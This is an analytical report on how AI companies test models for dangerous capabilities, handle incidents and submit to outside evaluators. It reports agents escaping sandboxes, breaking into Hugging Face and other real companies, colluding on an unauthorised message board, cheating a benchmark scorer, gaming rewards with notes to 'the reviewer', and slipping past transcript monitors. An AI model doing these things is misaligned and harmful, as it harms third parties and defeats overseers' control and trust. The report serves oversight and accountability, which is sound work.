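According to the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic fitted its trend 100 times with varied data, and 32 of the fits gave a factor of 2 or more. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore can't rule out a doubling and should treat the model as past the threshold. He is right that it can't rule out a doubling, but whether it should treat the model as past the threshold depends on the standard of proof. If Anthropic only has to give its best guess, "not reached" is reasonable because about two thirds of the fits were below 2, but if it has to rule the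 danger out, it hasn't done so. The policy's wording doesn't settle which standard applies.

A day later, Anthropic announced in its prospectus that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that both documents can be true, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company's direction. Still, it is odd to assign this threshold to a single model, since pace is a property of a series of models, so Anthropic applied the policy more faithfully in the prospectus.

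There is good reason to rely on expectations, because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them, and a company that waits for a clear doubling will find out late. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that it has failed to notice such an acceleration in time before. But expectations are harder to check than scores. The prospectus doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how large an acceleration it expects, or when. Anthropic also stopped METR from publishing material that included forecasts for future models.

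Mythos 5.2 was already on sale when Anthropic announced the decision, so the announcement had no visible effect on that release. The company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". Under its policy, Anthropic plans at this threshold to record all critical AI development activity, use AI to watch for harmful behaviour by staff and AI systems, do ambitious security research, and test its models' alignment systematically. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's reply to METR's study. In it, he promised a report on where the company stood against its policy. He agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was hard to know by how much.

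The other threshold, replacing Anthropic's researchers altogether, still looks some way off. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate the company's AI research, though it relayed Anthropic's report that the model solved a clear majority of internal tasks that each represented about a month of unpublished academic work. Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which means doing most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the share as 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, with no area of research fully automated. These figures are compatible with the claim that Claude can't replace the staff, but they would have been hard to reconcile with a claim that it made little difference to the pace of research.

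### Following an argument and refuting it

Anthropic's reasoning on automated research is the easiest to follow. It has published a definition of the threshold, a numerical estimate with its uncertainty, and the share of fits that crossed the threshold. It also let METR, an outside group, examine the data and disagree in public. The published argument has large gaps because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but no other company has published one as complete on whether AI is speeding up its own research.

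Yet an outsider would find it difficult to prove Anthropic wrong. After calculating a factor of 2.1, they would still have to establish the right baseline, how much of the gain came from AI, and where the trend is heading, and Anthropic could dispute each. In November, Anthropic changed its conclusion from "not reached" to "reached" in a day without any new measurement, which shows that the number alone does little to determine the conclusion.

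Google DeepMind makes a smaller claim that would be easier to refute. RE-Bench is public, and the company used METR's scaffold with few changes. If it publishes the alert threshold and the number of attempts, an outside team with access to the model could run the same tasks and might disprove the claim that Gemini scored below the threshold. That wouldn't disprove the broader claim that Gemini hadn't accelerated Google's research. Both kinds of claim are harder to test for OpenAI, because its most relevant problems come from its own projects and outsiders can't repeat them. OpenAI did classify GPT-6.2 Astra as High, which at least shows that its internal tests can lead to an unwelcome result.

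## When are the tests run, and how safely?

A company's staff usually start using a new model well before customers do. They let it write code, run experiments and work on internal systems, so if the model is good at hacking or inclined to sabotage, some of the danger starts when they get access. Tests that finish the week before the public release come too late to prevent harm during internal use. Testing before staff get access matters less for biological risks, because few employees are likely to use the model to try to cause a pandemic.

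For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside testers had finished before "broad" internal deployment, meaning that many teams have the model for normal use. OpenAI answered that its outside testers finished testing GPT-5.5 after that point. Meta's finished testing Muse Spark before it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't specify when testers finished for Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and xAI didn't specify any outside testing for Grok 4.1.

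This counts in Meta's favour, but OpenAI may have run its own tests before its staff got the model, since the question was only about outsiders. OpenAI was less reassuring when asked what safety testing it requires before broad internal use. It described how it monitors its coding agents but named no required test. It did acknowledge that a model with High hacking ability and long-range autonomy could plausibly copy itself out of the company or sabotage research.

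Tests can also come too early. Google DeepMind told the institute that it made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of tests, but it didn't mention them in the model card. Such changes probably don't matter, but readers can't judge that without knowing about them.

Later reports contain more about checks during training. In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For example, the model left notes to "the reviewer" in its code on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. A year earlier, Anthropic hadn't detected a similar habit in Claude 3.7 Sonnet until late in training. In August 2026, OpenAI began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for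 models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. These are mostly checks on behaviour, and neither company specified in its August post which capability tests must finish before staff get access to a model.

The Hugging Face attack is the best argument for testing models early. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and a policy that requires tests only before release would not have covered it. But the prototype did its damage during a test, so early testing helps only if the test is safe.

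### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Good elicitation makes a cyber test more dangerous because, with the safeguards off, the sandbox (the sealed-off environment where the model works) may be the only protection left.

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on the prototype and on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents reached the internet on July 8, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, which they had guessed might host material relevant to the test. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

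In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had shared an unauthorised message board. The agents found a way to cheat on all of ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

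OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet | None reported |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't required |
| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded an internal server, and staff found that they had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, added restrictions and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
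| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | None until July 19 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed these signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response, and says that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents didn't grasp the importance of the message board.

Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The Decoder reports that it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, worried that its own data might be affected. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI to its agents and a set of stolen credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned the rest when it asked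 Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI went public the next day, July 21.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by July 24. It reported them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and disclosed a fourth on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

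| Model | What it did | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 (January) | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | No, though it had earlier tried eight times to quit the task |
| Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's systems | No |
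| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* confirms that all four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a contractor that several AI companies use. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

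In July, Anthropic stressed that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape their sandbox, whereas Claude had used an internet connection that was already open. That reflects well on Claude's behaviour, but not on Anthropic's testing. OpenAI's sandbox at least took some effort to defeat, while anyone who had checked Anthropic's test machines for an internet connection would have found one. The earliest incident disclosed in July dated from April, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed.

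Anthropic also had to correct its first account. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing that everything was simulated. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the transcripts with clearer signs that the internet was real, and Mythos 5 still mostly carried on. The company now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing its task, and regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what it wrote. The September summary also says that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the victim's records, a detail missing from the July post.

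Internet access can be risky even when testers provide it on purpose. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 used such access to take a series of unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

### Meta, Google and a shared contractor

On August 6, The Information reported that a Meta model had also broken into another company's system during a test by Irregular. Meta then confirmed this to Fortune (2026). The model was Muse Spark 1.1, according to CTV News, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had allowed internet access. Meta said it was investigating, but didn't name the victim or describe the damage.

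In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular replied that the incident was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open. Semafor also counts OpenAI among the companies whose models got out while working with Irregular, but the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own research environment. When several companies rely on one contractor, a single mistake can affect all of them, and each company still has to check the contractor's setup itself.

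Google had no publicly known case at that point. Willison joked in early August that Gemini "really needs to catch up on accidentally cyberattacking other companies". Outsiders couldn't tell whether Gemini had stayed inside its test environments, Google hadn't looked for incidents, or Google had found one and not disclosed it.

### How the companies responded

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
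| Who noticed | Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI later traced it to its agents | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Not disclosed |
| Time until disclosure | 10 days after the first breach of Hugging Face, and one day after OpenAI realised | Six days after finding the first three, but up to about three months after they happened. About eight months for the fourth | Unknown. Meta confirmed the incident after a press report |
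| What it published | A 37-page report with dated warnings | Two detailed accounts and the Mythos 5 transcript | A short statement |
| What changed | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, a pause in training | Halted tests, real-time blocking, new rules for outside testers | Nothing announced with the statement |

OpenAI's report is the most useful on what went wrong inside the company, because it records decisions that turned out badly. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators who wrote the accompanying 91-page outside report to look only at July 7 to 13, which leaves out the warnings in May and June.

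OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and stopped all training and use of the prototype five days later. It now puts two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk tests. Staff are also now expected to pause work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On June 27, staff who had traced the activity to a test let the test continue.

Reuters reports that Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks" and internal ones briefly. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, some of which were still on hold at the end of August. Nolan (2026) notes that, among leading companies, only OpenAI had revealed such a pause before.

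Before outside testers could resume, Anthropic asked them to follow new rules. Sandboxes have no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation. They first have the model try to break out under close supervision, and they check that the task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look for another one. OpenAI lists impossible tasks among the causes of its own incident, and the early Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its target before it went looking elsewhere. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access. A monitor must also be able to flag and end any run that goes out of bounds.

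These rules are what good practice should look like, and other companies could adopt them immediately, but they came late. Anthropic had spent the spring hardening its security, with about 150 product engineers reassigned to help, and it admits that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by third parties.

Halting tests also delays results that a company needs. Anthropic announced on August 31 that external cyber testing had resumed, and it released Mythos 5.1 the next day. Outside testers may have had little time to examine that model's hacking ability, unless they had restarted well before the announcement.

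Both companies have also checked whether their new monitors would have caught past incidents. OpenAI says its system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's results are more informative because they include a failure. Its live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the ones that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as unreal. Both checks used attacks the companies had already studied, which are easier to catch than new ones.

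### Should disclosure count against a company?

Anthropic has the most known incidents of the three companies, with four, partly because it searched so thoroughly. After the first search missed one, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach in July had noticed anything. If Anthropic had waited for victims to complain, it might have reported no incidents and looked safer than OpenAI.

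Anthropic also disclosed that it had searched 141,006 runs. The three incidents it reported in July involved six of them, or about one in 23,500. Although the risk per run is low, it adds up for a company that runs its tests many thousands of times. If another company gives only a count of incidents and doesn't describe its search, that count can't be compared with Anthropic's rate.

Companies have other reasons to keep quiet about incidents. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted by SC Media, argues that if a victim of an AI agent files a criminal complaint, prosecutors will have to investigate. A scorecard that simply subtracts points for each known incident would add to the pressure by rewarding companies for not searching for them, which would make their tests less safe.

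It makes sense to judge how a company ran its tests separately from how it responded to incidents, because otherwise a company could excuse careless tests by publishing a thoughtful post after each accident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all let models under test reach other organisations' systems, which is weak practice however openly they discuss it. OpenAI's lapse was the most serious, since it had seen its agents get out before and restarted the tests anyway. Anthropic responded slightly better than OpenAI because it looked for incidents that no victim had reported to it, and Meta responded far worse than both. The fair rating for a company that has published neither an incident nor a search for one is "not shown".

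## Who outside the company checks the work?

An outside body can check a company's work by testing the model itself or by reviewing the company's tests and the conclusions it drew from them. Outside tests are now normal for the leading models, but reviews are rare. METR's record of its own work includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and one review of OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, an open-weight model. It includes none for Google DeepMind or Meta.

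A tester needs only the model, and after a release an ordinary account may be enough. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models that did not involve the developers. A reviewer needs the company to write down its argument and share unpublished evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it the draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered METR's questions, more than two dozen in all.

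An outside test provides a second score to compare with the company's, but it can't show that the company left out its worst result, moved a threshold after seeing the scores, or miscounted. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" in its case on automated research. METR also wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A second set of test scores would have supported the conclusion without showing that the report's argument for it was weak.

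The company usually decides whether a review takes place. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can also request one, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the Trust hadn't done so for the August report.

### Where outsiders disagreed with the company, and where they agreed

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, for security flaws. CAISI found two new ones, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and at first thought OpenAI's defences made them useless. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to take over the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.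 This was a test of safeguards, but it shows why a company benefits from outside testers who keep trying after the first defence holds.

Outside testers have also measured more ability than the company did. o3 scored no higher than o1 on OpenAI's version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but nine points higher on SecureBio's harder version.

METR has tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents by attacking them. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's system, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with someone from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control. METR reported new vulnerabilities in both systems in March and October 2026.

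In other cases the outsiders agreed with the company. SecureBio scored Astra at 57.8% on the virology test, close to the score of about 60% that OpenAI's own figures imply. In June, METR agreed with OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold for self-improvement. SecureBio's result is the better confirmation because SecureBio ran the questions itself, whereas METR had no robust measurement and relied partly on scores from OpenAI.

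Competitors can check each other too. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. A competitor has the skill and computing power to run these tests and a reason to find faults, but each company may go easy on the other in the hope of getting the same treatment.

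### What makes a tester independent?

A tester can be independent in some respects but not others. Its independence depends on who pays it, whether the company has a say in running the tester, who chooses the methods, how much the tester can see and for how long, and who decides what it may publish. The Future of Life Institute asked about most of these in the survey for its July 2026 index, and the table gives the answers on testing before release.

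| | Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers named | UK AI Security Institute, with a pointer to its system cards | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, two firms for jailbreaks | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Deloitte, four others |
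| Money | No clear answer | No financial ties with the two government institutes or METR | Pays its testers | No clear answer |
| Deepest access | No clear answer | Helpful-only model, with visible reasoning where needed | Filters off in the tester's domain | Helpful-only model |
| Findings from before release | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review and possible redaction, and Anthropic writes its own summary | Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish | Google DeepMind publishes its own summary | No clear answer |

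OpenAI reports no governance ties with Irregular, Apollo Research or SecureBio, but doesn't include them among the testers with no financial ties. Google DeepMind says its payments never depend on what the testers conclude. That rules out payment for a favorable conclusion, but a tester that depends on repeat business still has a reason to please the company.

METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepts free access and computing credits. It reported around $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026, so, unlike most testers, it could withstand losing a company's goodwill.

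Testers generally use their own methods, but the company controls the conditions. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gave testers higher usage limits than ordinary customers, but these limits still restrict how many attempts a tester can make. Google DeepMind doesn't log the sessions, and OpenAI will avoid keeping the data if a tester asks and it is technically feasible. Not keeping the test questions protects the tests, because the company could otherwise train its next model on them.

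No company that answered had let outsiders fine-tune the model or work directly with its weights, so outside testers can't do the further training that the companies' own elicitation lacks. Google DeepMind's outside testers also had to work around the model's trained refusals, which makes a low score from them harder to interpret than one from OpenAI's or Meta's testers.

Only two companies gave a clear answer about how long their testers had, and both said the longest period was between two and three weeks. The European code of practice suggests 20 business days, or four weeks, for evaluation in most cases.

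On this evidence, OpenAI had the deepest outside testing of the four companies. Besides the model, it gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. Testers can find far more weaknesses in a filter with that information than by guessing.

### Who controls what the public reads?

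OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards contain, including the passages on outside tests. Testers can publish freely about tests they run independently on a released model, but they need OpenAI's approval to publish anything from the period before release.

METR said that OpenAI's communications and legal teams reviewed its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, on the informal understanding that they were checking for confidential information. METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight".

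Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that testers may publish their findings after the company reviews and possibly redacts them. Google DeepMind keeps more control. It writes a high-level summary of its testers' findings for the model card or technical report and has the final say on the wording. In its answer, it did not mention any right for testers to publish separately. If Apollo Research found a problem in Gemini 3.1 Pro, the public would learn of it only through Google DeepMind's summary, if at all.

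OpenAI says that some evaluators, including the two government institutes, prefer not to publish all their findings, so the company isn't always the one keeping results private.

METR tried a better arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company could decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted. That statement is useful because it limits how much the missing parts could matter. The exercise covered AI agents causing harm inside the companies, so it doesn't help assess risks from biological weapons.

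### Audit Cards and levels of assurance

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard way to report who checked a model and under what conditions. An audit card covers six features: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It should also give the auditors' justifications, assumptions and limitations.

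They scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on these nine items, giving 2 for full information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what they evaluated (1.25), but averaged only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on how the company chose and paid the auditors. On that last item, 17 reports gave no information and the other three gave only minimal information. The outside evaluators did no better than the companies, as every report by METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute scored zero on it.

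The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report can get full marks by stating that nobody reviewed it and explaining why. METR's 2026 note on Sol would score much higher than METR's earlier reports because it covers METR's access, the confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's power to block conclusions.

An audit card lets readers see how weak a check was, but doesn't make the check stronger. *Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, proposes that auditors use private information to verify a company's safety claims, and that they examine the whole company rather than one model at a time. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much an audit can establish. At AAL-1, roughly the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private evidence, relies less on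 the company's word, and examines the whole company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit in practice.

Suppose a company claims that its model failed a hacking test. An auditor at AAL-1 might repeat the test on a model the company supplied. At AAL-2, the auditor might also search the company's records for other runs that the model passed. The auditor would need AAL-4 to be confident that the company hadn't supplied a weaker model and doctored the records.

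The proposal also tries to limit companies' influence over their auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would oversee them, just as one oversees the accountants who audit American public companies. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the model or its surroundings changed enough to undermine them. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work under such a system. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but accountants, insurers and product testers already operate on similar principles.

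### From pledges to evaluators in the building

Illinois will require annual outside audits starting in 2028, when today's flagship models will be more than a year old. California's registry of auditors is a smaller step because it doesn't by itself require companies to hire one. For now, outside checks in the United States are mostly voluntary.

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. At the end of the month, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the accord's pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the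 spotlight* (2026) notes that it was still unclear who would fund the evaluators, what they would see and who they would report to.

Accenture was an odd first choice of evaluator for Anthropic. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Anthropic will pay for it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

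The arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, is much stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to without revealing what they cover. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. That comparison is slightly generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose its inspectors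 or ask them to leave.

Redactions still removed much of the best evidence from METR's November study of research acceleration. METR began that work before the October terms came out, so the study isn't a fair test of those terms, and the next report will be a better one.

METR is the only evaluator with this access. Anthropic has two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic's judgment that its models fall short of CB-2 is among its least certain, so the outside reviewer of that judgment should have more freedom to investigate and publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

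OpenAI signed its first agreements on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal, by OpenAI's admission |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, and OpenAI chooses which staff they meet |
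| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research has the clearest rights to publish its findings. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

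These are useful projects by capable organisations, but they don't amount to employee-level access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves both who is on the evaluators' teams and which staff they may question. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They also aren't assigned to review how OpenAI tests for biological or cyber capabilities, because the first round concentrates on alignment and safeguards.

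ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. They probably do, because the accord is vague. The agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, but OpenAI calls them a first phase and plans a second project with Transluce, with broader access, in early 2027.

The agreements followed a dispute over contact with evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but interviews are less useful if staff think they could be fired for answering frankly. Evaluators therefore need both permission to talk to staff and written protection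 for the staff they interview.

### The reasons for limiting access

Companies reasonably worry that outsiders will leak or lose valuable information. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they hadn't reached anything sensitive. An evaluator that holds an unreleased model's weights or a working test of bioweapons capabilities is an attractive target, and it will rarely have a large company's security budget. The best solution is for evaluators to work inside the company, as METR's team at Anthropic does, using the company's hardware and offices so that much less information has to leave.

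Trade secrets are harder to handle, because the same fact can be commercially valuable and important to safety. Details of a model's training, for example, could help a competitor but also show that the company had accidentally taught the model to hide its mistakes. A company allowed to redact anything valuable could therefore redact the main evidence against itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* answers that companies already show such secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict agreements. It suggests letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on site. The public would still have to trust these auditors, but they would have seen the evidence. Letting evaluators object publicly to redactions also makes it riskier for a company to abuse its right to redact.

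Outside evaluators have little time because companies want to release models quickly and there aren't enough skilled evaluators. METR passed up the chance to test GPT-5.5 directly because it lacked the capacity. Its staff initially had two days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and further visits brought the total to six. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

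More money would help with staffing, but an evaluator who arrives two weeks before a release will still be rushed. An evaluator already working inside the company can follow a model through training and raise a problem while there is time to fix it.

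## How do existing scorecards rank the companies?

The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year, is the newest broad ranking of AI companies on safety. Its summer 2026 edition ranks Anthropic first overall but OpenAI first in risk assessment, the domain that includes dangerous-capability evaluations.

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. An indicator is a set of facts on one subject, such as whether a company runs uplift trials or how it treats whistleblowers. Seven outside experts on AI research and governance then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew well. They graded against absolute standards, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to points (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F),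 averaged them within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk Assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

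One sentence in the institute's report gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but the report's tables give it a C, as did Axios. The C fits the numbers better, because the institute appears to award the highest letter that a score reaches, and OpenAI's score is below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

### Where Anthropic's lead comes from

The index's Risk Assessment domain has six indicators. Three cover a company's own dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation and uplift trials. The other three cover independent review of those evaluations, outside testing before release, and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws). Reviewers gave one grade for all six, so the index has no separate grade for dangerous-capability evaluations. The elicitation indicator concerns how openly a company describes its methods rather than how well they work.

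Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ here, which means a score of at least 2.3 and less than 2.7. The summer results give only letter grades for the domains, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic could be anywhere from 0.01 to just under 0.4 points.

The institute attributes OpenAI's lead to a broader set of evaluations and more varied outside testing. The second reason holds up well, since OpenAI gave outside testers the deepest access of the companies that answered the institute's questions. The first is harder to accept, because OpenAI reported no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind both ran some for their flagship models. The institute mentions the lack of such tests as a gap in Meta's work. Two reviewers called OpenAI's coverage the broadest, perhaps because of the variety of its biology and cyber tests. Another reviewer preferred Anthropic's evaluations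 of automated AI research, scheming and misalignment.

Anthropic's overall lead has little to do with how it tests for dangerous capabilities. If each letter grade is converted to the lowest score it allows, Anthropic beat OpenAI by 1.0 points in governance and accountability, 0.7 in current harms, 0.6 in information sharing and 0.4 in safety frameworks, and the two tied in existential safety. About 85% of the lead comes from the first three domains, which cover things like whistleblowing policies, privacy, military contracts, and whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot. These all matter for safety, but a company could do well on every one and still test its models badly.

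Similarly, near the bottom of the table, xAI ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall but above them in risk assessment, because it published some biology and cyber tests and they published none.

The letter grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks, the two domains closest to evaluations, don't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks first on the two combined. OpenAI leads on risk assessment by less than 0.4, and Anthropic leads on safety frameworks by less than 0.7.

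### What changed since winter 2025

Anthropic had the best score in every domain, including risk assessment, in the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, which used evidence up to November 8, 2025. That edition gave numerical scores for risk assessment. The summer edition gave letter grades, so the table below shows the range of scores that each letter covers.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
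|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B (3.18) | C+ (2.3 to 2.7) |
| OpenAI | B (3.00) | C+ (2.3 to 2.7) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.68) | C+ (2.3 to 2.7) |
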